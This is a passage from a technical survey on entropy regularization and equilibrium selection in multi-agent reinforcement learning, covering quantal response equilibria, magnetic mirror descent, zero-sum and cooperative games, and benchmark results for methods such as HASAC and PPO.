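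The number of equilibria also depends on how much of the partner's behavior an agent averages over. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, considers a large population in which each agent observes the actions of k others and gives a logit response to that sample. If k is 1, there is exactly one equilibrium, and play approaches it from any start. In the Stag Hunt at τ = 0.2, agents at this equilibrium hunt stag 7.6% of the time, which matches each hunter's long-run frequency in the random walk. As k grows, the rule approaches the ordinary logit response to the whole policy, which at that temperature has three QRE, including a stable one near stag that one-sample agents lack. Training with large batches and small steps averages over many sampled actions, so it should resemble the smooth learning dynamics more than the random walk.

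The two models share an objective. The Gibbs distribution maximizes the average potential plus τ times the entropy of the joint action, over all probability distributions on joint actions. When agents choose independently, the joint entropy is the sum of their individual entropies, so this objective equals the modified potential that smooth learners climb. For the Stag Hunt at τ = 1, the objective's maximum is 2.22 if the hunters' choices may be correlated and 2.05 if they must be independent. At low temperatures, both maximizing distributions put most of their probability on the joint action with the highest potential.

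The random walk therefore identifies the highest peak, which in a potential game is also the highest peak for trained policies, but its escape times do not apply to those policies. At τ = 0.2, two hunters in the walk leave stag-stag after about 300 revisions on average, while smooth learners near the stag QRE never leave. Real training falls between the two, because updates based on sampled play are noisy and could push the policies out of the stag region. The size of that noise depends on the batch size and learning rate as well as on τ, so the walk's exponential formula cannot predict how long the escape would take.

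## Zero-sum games: mirror descent toward a unique equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium, unlike in the Stag Hunt. The harder problem is reaching an equilibrium, because unregularized learners tend to circle it or spiral away from it. An entropy term can make them converge, and it leaves exactly one quantal response equilibrium (QRE) at each temperature τ above zero. As τ falls toward zero, this QRE approaches the most random Nash equilibrium.

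### Interchangeable strategies

The value v of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee itself, and also the lowest to which the second player can limit it. At any equilibrium, the first player's strategy earns at least v against every opponent, and the second player's strategy gives up at most v. So if the players take their strategies from two different equilibria, the first player still earns exactly v, and neither can gain by deviating. In the Stag Hunt, unlike in a zero-sum game, mixing equilibria can hurt a player, since a hunter who follows the stag equilibrium while the partner follows the hare equilibrium gets nothing.

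With entropy terms, the first player's strategy x and the second player's strategy y solve

max over x, min over y: u(x, y) + τH(x) − τH(y),

where u is the first player's expected payoff. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, use this form of the problem and note that its solution is unique. The regularized game is itself zero-sum, so if it had two equilibria, their strategies would be interchangeable. Some player would then have two different best replies to the same opponent, but the logit response is always a single policy.

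Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* that the optimal strategies in a one-move game are unique even when the players have different temperatures, and they solve multi-stage games by working backward from the last stage. The principal branch is therefore the only curve of QRE in a two-player zero-sum game. It has no turning points, so heating and cooling cannot move the players from one equilibrium to another as they do in the Stag Hunt.

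### The limit has the most entropy

Let (x, y) be the QRE at temperature τ, and let (x*, y*) be any Nash equilibrium of the original game. At the QRE, neither player can gain by switching to its Nash strategy when the entropy bonus counts:

u(x, y) + τH(x) ≥ u(x*, y) + τH(x*)

−u(x, y) + τH(y) ≥ −u(x, y*) + τH(y*).

Adding the two lines gives

τ[H(x) + H(y)] ≥ τ[H(x*) + H(y*)] + u(x*, y) − u(x, y*).

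The strategy x* earns at least v against any opposing strategy, and y* gives up at most v, so the last two terms sum to at least zero. At any temperature, the QRE therefore has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium. As τ goes to zero, the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, which also has at least as much total entropy as any other.

Only one Nash equilibrium can meet this condition. Any mixture of two of a player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, and entropy is strictly concave, so each player has exactly one equilibrium strategy with the highest entropy. Because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, these two strategies together form an equilibrium. Unequal temperatures lead to the same limit if their ratio stays fixed. In the coordination game with payoffs of 14 and 26, by contrast, the relative temperatures determined the outcome.

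Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but duplicating an action creates more. Suppose the player who wants to match can show heads with the left hand, heads with the right hand, or tails. Any strategy that shows heads half the time is an equilibrium strategy, however the player divides heads between the hands. Dividing them evenly, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), gives the highest entropy, 1.04, compared with 0.69 for using only one hand for heads.

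At very high temperature, this player chooses each of the three actions a third of the time and so shows heads too often. At τ = 1, each version of heads has a probability of 29.3% and tails 41.3%. At τ = 0.1, these probabilities are 25.1% and 49.8%. The two versions always have equal probabilities because they earn the same payoff.

### When the choice matters

All these divisions earn the same against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, but the choice can matter when the opponent makes mistakes. Suppose the opponent can also forfeit, which pays the matching player 3 if that player showed heads with the right hand and 1 otherwise. A good opponent never forfeits, so the matching player's equilibrium strategies do not change.

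Against an opponent who forfeits 10% of the time and otherwise chooses heads and tails equally often, a matching player earns 0.1 a round by using only the left hand for heads and 0.2 by using only the right. The maximum-entropy strategy earns 0.15 because it uses both hands, even though the right hand never does worse than the left and sometimes does better.

Lowering the temperature τ does not correct this. The right hand's advantage is proportional to the opponent's probability of forfeiting, which shrinks exponentially as τ falls. Even after division by τ, the advantage goes to zero, so the logit response still gives the two hands nearly equal probability. An entropy bonus for both players is therefore a poor substitute for training against opponents who make realistic mistakes.

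### Magnetic mirror descent

A unique target is useful only if learners reach it. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, introduce an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Each round, a player with current policy π estimates the value q(a) of every action against the opponent's current policy. It then moves to the policy π′ that maximizes

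Σ π′(a) q(a) − τ KL(π′‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π′‖π).

The middle term pulls the policy toward a reference policy ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. The other terms work as in entropic mirror descent, and a larger step size η allows bigger moves. The solution is

π′(a) ∝ [π(a) · ρ(a)^(ητ) · exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + ητ)).

If the magnet is uniform, this is the multiplicative update of smooth Q-learning and natural policy gradient, with the step size reduced to η/(1 + ητ). If the magnet is another fixed policy, the entropy argument still works with divergence from the magnet replacing entropy, so the regularized equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium closest to the magnet as τ goes to zero.

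Ordinary matching pennies shows why the pull is necessary. The matching player shifts toward the opponent's more common side, and the opponent shifts away from the matching player's more common side. When both players are near 50/50 and use η = 0.1 with no magnet, their distance from 50/50 grows by about 0.5% a round. Adding a uniform magnet with τ = 0.1 makes the distance shrink by about 0.5% a round. If η rises to 0.4 while τ stays at 0.1, the steps are too large for the pull to offset, and the distance grows by 3.6% a round.

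Sokota and colleagues prove that the policies converge if

η ≤ τ/L²,

where L bounds how strongly the payoffs respond to changes in the policies. In a one-move game, L can be the largest payoff in absolute value, which is 1 in matching pennies. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the QRE and the current policies then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ each round. Optimizers call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially over time.

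Under this condition, reducing the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 makes guaranteed convergence about a hundred times slower. With η = τ = 0.1, the divergence is guaranteed to halve every 70 rounds. At τ = 0.01, the largest permitted step size is also 0.01, and the guaranteed halving time rises to about 6,900 rounds.

The theorem concerns the last iterate, the players' current policies. Many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all policies over a run approaches equilibrium. Averaging is easy with a table of probabilities but awkward with neural networks, because it requires storing many old networks or training another one to imitate their average.

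Sokota and colleagues treat games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker, in two ways. In the first, a player optimizes its whole plan for the game, with a bonus for entropy at each decision, weighted by how likely the player's own earlier choices are to lead there. The convergence proof covers this version. In the second, the player applies the update separately at each decision, as a reinforcement learning program would. This version also converged in their experiments, but they have no proof that it does so in general. Its target is a different kind of QRE, to which the maximum-entropy argument does not directly apply.

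### Cooling the players or moving the magnet

At a fixed temperature, the players reach the QRE and remain exploitable. In the matching game with two versions of heads, the opponent shows heads 41% of the time at τ = 1. A matching player who always shows tails would win 0.17 a round against that opponent. At τ = 0.1, the same player would win 0.034 a round.

One way to reduce this error is to lower the temperature and the step size together. Another is to keep both constant and let the magnet slowly follow the current policy, so that its pull weakens as the two get closer. Sokota and colleagues tried both methods on four small games, including two simplified forms of poker, and in both cases the current policies approached a Nash equilibrium. Both methods did at least as well as counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for solving poker, though an improved version, CFR+,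 did best. These results are experimental, since the theorem covers only a fixed temperature and magnet.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove convergence for a version that moves the magnet in stages. The players first solve the regularized game for one magnet, then make the solution the next magnet, and repeat. If z* is a Nash equilibrium, ρ the current magnet and z the solution for it, then

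D(z*, ρ) ≥ D(z*, z) + D(z, ρ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence or a similar measure of distance. Each stage thus brings the players closer to z* by at least the distance between the solution and the old magnet. That distance is zero only if the magnet is already a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes an equilibrium that gives every pure strategy some probability, which excludes many games with clearly bad moves. It also assumes an exact solution at each stage, so it does not cover the neural-network version.

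With a moving magnet, the equilibrium the players reach can depend on their initial policies. In the duplicated matching game, suppose the matching player starts with heads-left at 40%, heads-right at 20% and tails at 40%, and uses this policy as the first magnet. The two versions of heads always have equal payoffs, so the update never changes their 2:1 ratio, and the player ends at (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). Cooling with a uniform magnet leads to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) from any start, as long as the cooling is slow enough for the player to stay near the QRE. Both final policies earn the same payoff against a perfect opponent.

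### Regularized Nash dynamics and Stratego

Julien Perolat and colleagues introduced an earlier method with moving references, regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), in 2021. It pulls players toward the reference policy by changing their rewards, so a player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does. The players learn until they are close to a fixed point, which then becomes the new reference. The method converges to a Nash equilibrium in the ideal case where the players reach each fixed point exactly.

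Sokota and colleagues compare magnetic mirror descent with the original results for this approach in Leduc poker, a small benchmark game. The earlier method's best exploitability was about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations, which magnetic mirror descent matched in fewer than 1,000. R-NaD later trained DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepNash moved gradually from one reference to the next and approximated each fixed point with a running average of its network's weights.

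DeepNash did not surpass the best human Stratego players, despite years of work and millions of dollars' worth of computation. Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), surpassed them and cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos uses strong regularization and large updates early in training and reduces both later, much as the condition η ≤ τ/L² requires. It also searches for better moves during play, so the match does not show how much the schedule contributed.

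### Looking ahead instead of taking smaller steps

In 2021, Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi instead proposed two extragradient methods. In the basic version, each player first makes a trial update. It then evaluates its actions against the opponent's trial policy, an estimate of the opponent's next policy, and uses those values to update its own original policy.

This allows larger steps. Near equilibrium in matching pennies, with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the players' distance from 50/50 shrinks by about 11% a round, whereas under magnetic mirror descent it grows by 3.6%. This version has to evaluate the payoffs twice in every round. The other version avoids the second evaluation by reusing earlier payoffs for the trial update.

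Sokota and colleagues compared both methods with magnetic mirror descent on four one-move games taken from the board game Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player. All three converged exponentially to the QRE. Because the QRE is unique at a given temperature, the choice of algorithm affects speed and computation but not which equilibrium the players approach.

### Exploitability in larger games

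Researchers long assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO would fail in these games. In the 2022 experiments, Sokota and colleagues trained PPO with the default settings of a popular library, and it did not reliably become less exploitable. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected the settings were at fault and ran a much larger comparison in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

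They used five games, each with between 6 and 27 million situations in which a player might have to act. One was liar's dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, played on 3×3 boards where players cannot see each other's moves. For each game, they tested seven algorithms with 50 settings each, training each setting three times. They then trained each algorithm's five best settings ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

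They measure exploitability as the average result of a perfect opponent who plays each side half the time. It is 0 at a Nash equilibrium and 1 if that opponent always wins. PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third policy gradient method did best overall, with about equal results. R-NaD sometimes came close but usually did worse. So did neural fictitious self-play, which trains against an average of past policies.

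Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a population of policies by repeatedly training best responses, mostly failed. In the four board games, only the best tenth of its settings had an exploitability below about 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game, and the median was 0.99 or higher. Magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of hidden Hex. Both figures were measured against a trained opponent rather than a perfect one, so they may be too low. Even so, these agents are well short of equilibrium. A version of CFR that stores every situation in a table reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games.

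The entropy coefficient had a large effect. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven widely used libraries are between 0 and 0.01. This supports the suspicion that earlier studies gave PPO too little regularization. Rudolph and colleagues may have favored the policy gradient methods by starting their entropy coefficient search at 0.05, a value already known to work, while starting the search for most other settings at library defaults. Four of the five games are also quite similar.

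These results now have some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a policy gradient method approaches a regularized equilibrium through self-play in sequential games with hidden information. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

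### When uniform randomness is a poor target

An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward every action equally, including useless ones. Maidment and colleagues tested this by adding a forfeit action to three small games. In a harder version, players also had to walk across a grid to carry out each move, and they forfeited if they did not arrive in time. Almost every random walk ends in a forfeit. They compared two kinds of entropy schedule with a magnet that follows a running average of the policy network's weights. The table gives the exploitability for two of the games, and its moving-magnet column is for the magnet policy itself.

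| Game | Entropy, constant or linear decline | Entropy, power-law decline | Moving magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.249 |
| with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.201 |
| with grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel (a bidding card game) | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| with grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.105 |

The differences in the first row are not statistically significant. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, a strong entropy bonus keeps the agents wandering and forfeiting. Once the bonus is weak enough for them to reach their targets, it is too weak to keep them mixing between rock, paper and scissors, and they settle near a single action. A moving magnet stops pulling the agents toward forfeits once they learn to avoid them, but it still limits sudden moves toward a single action.

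Besides better schedules, less noisy estimates of which actions were good can lower exploitability. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents at a mixed equilibrium never stop randomizing, so the random choice of later actions keeps adding noise to PPO's estimates of which earlier actions were good. When they averaged over the possible later actions instead, exploitability fell by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines that included magnetic mirror descent. In the fighting game studied in *FootsiesGym* (2026), PPO performed about equally well with a fixed entropy coefficient and with a large one that declined during training.

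Exploitability is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so these comparisons cannot show whether the agents approach the equilibrium with the most entropy. Which equilibrium they reach hardly matters for two players who want a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but it does matter in zero-sum games with more than two players.

### Networks of many players

In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbors in a network, using the same action in all of them. The game is zero-sum if the agents' payoffs always add up to zero. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, different equilibria can give an agent different payoffs.

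Leonardos and colleagues study a chain of agents that each play heads or tails. Each agent wins 1 for matching the next agent and 1 for differing from the previous one, and loses 1 each time it fails to do so. A dummy agent at the start always plays heads, and another at the end always plays tails. With three ordinary agents between them, the first and third play tails at every equilibrium. The second earns zero whatever it plays, because it wins against one neighbor and loses to the other. If the second plays heads, the first earns 0 and the third earns 2. These payoffs are swapped if it plays tails.

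The entropy term determines the second agent's choice. If all agents have the same temperature, their only QRE has the second agent playing heads half the time, and in the limit the first and third agents earn 1 each. The maximum-entropy argument extends to these networks because the payoff terms still cancel when added over all agents, so the limit is the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy. In the chain, this equilibrium divides the winnings equally, but the argument doesn't imply that payoffs will be equal or high in general.

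The proof by Leonardos and colleagues that smooth Q-learning converges to a unique QRE covers these networks, as long as every agent has a positive temperature and initially gives every action some probability. When all agents carry equal weight in the zero-sum condition, the total Kullback-Leibler divergence from the QRE to the current policies falls at the rate

Σ τᵢ [KL(pᵢ‖xᵢ) + KL(xᵢ‖pᵢ)], summed over the agents i,

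where pᵢ is agent i's policy at the QRE and xᵢ is its current policy. The agents' payoffs do not appear because their effects cancel. If every temperature is at least 0.1, the divergence halves at least once every seven units of time.

They also simulated a chain of seven ordinary agents, with 100 runs for each set of temperatures. With no exploration, the even-numbered agents ended with different policies in different runs, so their neighbors' payoffs varied too. When only the first three agents explored, the fourth and sixth still had no consistent policy. The third agent's payoff also varied, even though it was exploring, because it depends on what the fourth does. When all seven explored, every run ended at the same QRE. So one agent's temperature is not always enough to determine the outcome in a network, whereas in the Stag Hunt a single high-temperature agent could move both hunters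 to hare.

### Beyond zero-sum games

Payoffs no longer cancel in general-sum games, where agents can gain or lose together. Several QRE can exist at low temperatures, as in the Stag Hunt. Magnetic mirror descent can still converge to one of them, but which one depends on the initial policies, the magnet and the temperature schedule.

The same training methods can still work well outside zero-sum games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and achieved the best results so far in games with two to five players. The zero-sum theorems do not explain this success. Hanabi players can give the same hint different meanings, so several incompatible conventions can each become an equilibrium as the temperature falls.

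## Experiments on whether maximum-entropy agents escape poor equilibria

Researchers who train cooperative teams with deep reinforcement learning often credit entropy with keeping agents out of poor equilibria. Liu and colleagues, for example, conclude that random policies help agents "escape from suboptimal equilibria". The theory supports this for some payoffs and predicts the opposite for others, so the first thing to check in an experiment is its payoffs.

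### Relative overgeneralization

The main reason to doubt the claim is relative overgeneralization, a failure that Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018) describe in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*. Agents settle on a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it earns more, on average, against arbitrary actions by its partner than its action in the better equilibrium does. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes this failure to the payoffs from deviating. At least one agent can receive less by deviating unilaterally from the better equilibrium than the lowest payoff from deviating unilaterally from the worse one.

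*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first action and −6 if only one does. The first action is the better choice only if the partner picks it more than 40% of the time. A partner choosing at random picks it 33% of the time, so untrained agents learn to avoid it.

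In the Climbing game, a standard test of this problem, two agents share these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, the row agent earns 3.7 on average with C and loses more than 6 with either A or B. The column agent also does best with C. Once the row agent mostly plays C, the column agent earns more by switching to B, and the row agent then earns more by doing the same. Both agents stay with B, which earns them 7, because an agent that switches to A alone gets −30.

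Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an entropy term often dominates early training. The term keeps each agent's policy close to random, which makes safe actions look best to its partners.

### The penalty game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced both the Climbing game and the penalty game in 1998. In the penalty game, the shared reward depends on a penalty k:

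| | First | Middle | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | k |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a uniformly random partner, the first and third actions each earn (10 + k)/3 and the middle action earns 2/3, so the middle action is best when k is below −8. With k = −100 and τ = 60, in the only quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent chooses the middle action 44% of the time and each of the other two 28%. If both agents instead always took their most probable action, they would earn 2 instead of the maximum of 10.

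Cooling the agents slowly can instead take them to an equilibrium worth 10, because the first and third actions are interchangeable. When the partner is more likely to choose the first action than the third, the first has the higher expected payoff, by 110 times the difference between those two probabilities. Below τ of about 25, this effect is strong enough for any slight shared preference to grow. At τ = 20 the agents can settle at 47% on the first action, 49% on the middle and 5% on the third, and at τ = 10 the first action has risen to 64%. Further cooling takes them to the equilibrium worth 10. Agents follow the symmetric QRE to the middle action only if they start with no preference between the first and third actions and never acquire one by chance.

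This may explain a puzzling result from Christianos and colleagues, who tested the game with k = −100. Two common policy gradient methods, MAPPO (a multi-agent version of PPO) and MAA2C, reached an equilibrium worth 10, although both settled on a worse outcome in the Climbing game. Randomly initialized networks and small batches would easily give the agents a preference between the two good actions. If a partner has stopped using the third action, the first has a higher expected payoff than the middle one when the partner picks the first more than a sixth of the time. The Climbing game is a cleaner test of relative overgeneralization because it has no interchangeable pair of good actions, so agents can't escape the same way.

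### When noise does free the agents

Noise helps when the agents are stuck at an equilibrium whose actions are not the best replies to a random partner. Liu and colleagues motivate their method with such a case, the team game introduced earlier, in which equilibria A, B and C are worth 5, 10 and 20 and any mismatch gives −20. Against a random partner, A averages −11.7, B −10 and C −6.7, so high temperatures favor C, the best equilibrium.

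Against a partner that starts by choosing A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the average payoff is −5 for A, −14 for B and −12 for C, so agents without an entropy term converge on A. Liu and colleagues calculate the action probabilities that exact regularized updates reach from the same starting point. The last column is calculated from those probabilities and excludes the entropy bonus.

| Temperature τ | Final probability of A | Final probability of C | Average reward |
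|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 98% | 1% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2% | 96% | 16.5 |
| 15 | 13% | 74% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 25% | 47% | −7.3 |

Somewhere between τ = 5 and τ = 10, the noise becomes strong enough to move the agents from A to C. At τ = 15 they still favor C, but they mismatch so often that they earn less than at the worst equilibrium. To get the full 20, a designer would have to lower the temperature afterward or have the agents always take their most probable action.

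Relative overgeneralization does not arise in this game, so the game cannot show that entropy overcomes it. Poor starting policies hold the agents back, and unregularized agents that started at random would also learn C. The calculation is good evidence for the narrower claim that entropy can undo a poor start when the best equilibrium action is also the best response to a random partner.

### Choosing among joint actions

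In the penalty game, the trouble arises because each agent averages over its partner's actions. A softmax over joint actions, which gives each combination a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), avoids this by making the best combinations the most probable at every temperature. With k = −100 and τ = 10, each combination worth 10 has a probability of 26%, compared with 11% for the one worth 2. For a team, log-linear learning produces this same Gibbs distribution in the long run.

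If agents sampled their own actions from this distribution independently, each would choose the first action 35% of the time and the third action 35% of the time, and they would incur the penalty in about a quarter of rounds. Agents that act separately therefore need some way to settle on the same combination of actions.

Wei and colleagues use annealing in multi-agent soft Q-learning. A central critic estimates the value of every joint action. Each agent learns a policy over joint actions but carries out only its own part. Training begins at a high temperature so that the agents search the whole joint action space, and then the temperature falls quickly so that they commit to one joint action.

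"Multiagent Soft Q-Learning" tests its method on a one-move game in which two agents each choose a number. The reward has a broad peak worth 0 and a narrow one worth 10, and from almost everywhere the gradient points toward the broad peak. The agents trained at a temperature of τ = 1 for the first 100 of 150 epochs, and τ then fell to 0.001 over 15 epochs. They reached the narrow peak in 72% of 50 runs. MADDPG, an earlier method that also has a central critic, never reached it, because it improves each agent's action against partner actions drawn from past play.

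The comparison supports learning over joint actions, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy because the two methods also differ in how they represent policies and whether they anneal the temperature. An independent learner with the same temperature schedule would have been the natural control.

Opponent modeling offers another route. In probabilistic recursive reasoning, a method from Ying Wen and colleagues, each agent predicts how its partner would respond to each of its own actions, and the prediction gives more weight to replies that earn more. An agent's action is then worth roughly a soft maximum over the partner's replies:

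τ ln(average of exp(reward/τ) over the partner's actions).

This is the risk-seeking value from the discussion of noisy play, with β = 1/τ and a random partner. The table gives its values in the penalty game with k = −100.

| How the agent values an action | First | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a random partner | −30 | 0.7 |
| Soft maximum, τ = 20 | −2.4 | 0.7 |
| Soft maximum, τ = 1 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
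| Maximum | 10 | 2 |

The soft maximum favors the first action only when τ is below about 13. At higher temperatures, it is too close to an average, and relative overgeneralization returns. An optimistic opponent model therefore works best at low temperatures, even though high temperatures are better for exploration.

Joint methods also require more computation as teams grow, because n agents with K actions each have Kⁿ joint actions. Value estimates for rarely tried joint actions are also unreliable, according to *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021), which applies a softmax only to joint actions that differ from the current best estimate in at most one agent's action. For ten agents with ten actions each, this reduces ten billion joint actions to 91. But if the current best estimate is a poor equilibrium, the smaller set excludes any better equilibrium that requires two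 or more agents to change actions together.

### How HASAC works

Liu and colleagues extend soft actor-critic to teams whose members may have different roles and separate networks. Their algorithm, heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic (HASAC), trains the team on the maximum-entropy objective, with the agents' entropies added together.

A central critic learns the value of joint actions, including future entropy bonuses. The agents then update one at a time in a random order. Each moves toward its logit response to the new policies of agents that have already updated and the old policies of the rest. Updating in turn prevents the alternation that can occur when all agents respond at once. Since all agents share one objective and no exact update lowers it, a full round of exact updates doesn't lower it either.

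The main theorem states that exact updates converge to a QRE. At a QRE, no agent can raise the regularized objective alone, but several agents might raise it by changing their policies together. The QRE they reach may therefore not be the best one. In the matrix game at τ = 1, the agents converge on A, which is worth 5, although a QRE near C is worth almost 20.

The same example contradicts one of the paper's supporting propositions, which states that a round of sequential updates finds the set of independent policies closest to the softmax over joint actions. At τ = 1 the closest policies concentrate on C, but the updates lead to A. The proof compares the new policies with an arbitrary alternative as if agents later in the order responded to that alternative, but they respond to the new policies. The convergence theorem still holds because it requires only that the objective never falls.

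### HASAC on benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested HASAC on 35 tasks from six benchmarks, with at least four random seeds per algorithm, and report that it performed best on 31. The tasks include controlling robot limbs, handling objects with two robot hands, playing football and fighting battles in the video game StarCraft. The table gives median win rates, in percent, on four of the eight StarCraft maps. HAPPO is a version of PPO with sequential updates, and QMIX learns action values.

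| Map | HASAC | HAPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 7.0 |
| corridor | 90.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 82.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.5 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 87.5 |

HASAC clearly performs well, but the reasons are less certain. It reuses old experience from a replay buffer, while MAPPO and HAPPO learn only from fresh data. In three of the hardest robot-hand tasks, no method that needs fresh data succeeded within ten million steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to inefficient use of samples.

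The comparison with a deterministic version of HASAC is more informative, since that version also reuses old experience. It adds a fixed amount of random noise to its actions and has no entropy objective. On a task where four agents control the legs of a simulated ant, regular HASAC scored higher and varied less between runs. The deterministic version differs in both its exploration and its objective, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

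Sequential updates also helped. On each of the nine robot-hand tasks, HASAC scored about 1% to 26% higher than a version that updates all agents at once. In several tasks, the difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

Liu and colleagues fixed the temperature τ at 0.2 for the ant, 0.002 for one StarCraft map, 0.0001 and 0.001 for the two football tasks, and 0.00005 for one robot-hand task. For most other tasks, the program adjusted τ during training to keep entropy near a target. Because rewards have different scales, a small τ can still matter. But the agents that did well in the matrix game needed a temperature comparable to the rewards at stake, and the benchmark results don't show that the temperature was high enough to remove a poor equilibrium in those tasks.

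### What a higher return can show

In the two football tasks, MAPPO and HAPPO won about 80% of their games and HASAC won a higher share. Liu and colleagues describe the lower scores as convergence to a suboptimal Nash equilibrium. A plateau in the training curve does not establish that the agents reached an equilibrium, because they may have stopped improving at a point where one of them could still gain by changing its policy.

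To check whether a team has reached an equilibrium, researchers could freeze all agents but one and train that one further on the original reward. If its return improves, the team was not at an equilibrium. They could also start regularized and unregularized agents at the same poor equilibrium, remove the entropy term at the end, and compare where they finish. Without such tests, a higher score could come from better exploration within a run, faster learning or a better critic rather than escape from a poor equilibrium.

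*DICE* (2026), which studies teams of language models, distinguishes two effects of entropy. Entropy can improve exploration at almost any temperature, but it reduces several possible equilibria to one only if the temperature is high enough.

In the matrix game, exact updates at τ = 5 stay at A, but agents trained with HASAC at that temperature ended at C. Liu and colleagues suggest that randomness from learning on sampled experience caused the discrepancy. If so, the agents escaped a poor equilibrium because of sampling noise, and the entropy term alone was not enough.

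Later work has not settled the matter. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), which applies HASAC to simulated air combat, repeats the claim that HASAC is a remedy for suboptimal equilibria. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) includes a more useful experiment, which varies only MAPPO's entropy coefficient in a public goods game on a grid, where agents decide whether to contribute to shared pots. A factor r multiplies the contributions before the group divides them. In the usual version with groups of five, a contributor gets back r/5 of what it puts in, so it gains from contributing to a single pot only when r is above 5.

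All runs started with cooperators in one half of the grid and defectors in the other, and the entropy coefficient ranged from 0 to 0.5. When r was below 5, cooperation appeared only with coefficients above 0.01, and larger coefficients produced it at lower values of r. When r was above 5, more entropy reduced cooperation. Part of this pattern would arise even if entropy had no effect on what agents learn, because an agent that chooses at random cooperates half the time. Measuring cooperation after removing the randomness would show how much of the change came from learned preferences.

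*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) finds that, in a game where the agents' behavior changes their environment, entropy can eliminate the outcome in which everyone defects and enlarge the set of starting points that lead to cooperation. But exploration only keeps agents trying cooperation, and does not itself give cooperation a payoff advantage.

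Adding enough entropy to remove the influence of the starting point may not help agents escape poor equilibria. Forkel and colleagues found that in one toy game and in the card game Yokai, when the entropy coefficient was high enough for all runs to learn the same policy, that policy was very poor, even after it was made greedy.

### Influencing how the partner learns

An agent can also improve its chances of reaching a good equilibrium by accounting for its partner's learning. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies Meta-MAPG, which adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. One accounts for the effect of an agent's current policy on its own later updates, and the other for the effect on its partner's.

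In the Stag Hunt analyzed earlier, the partner correction pushes toward stag from every pair of mixed policies. If one hunter hunts stag with probability x, its partner gains 2.5x − 1.5 by choosing stag over hare, so raising x shifts the partner's next update toward stag. This shift benefits the first hunter, whose payoff rises by 0.5 + 2.5x per unit increase in the partner's probability of hunting stag. An entropy bonus instead pushes toward random play and, in this game, ultimately toward hare.

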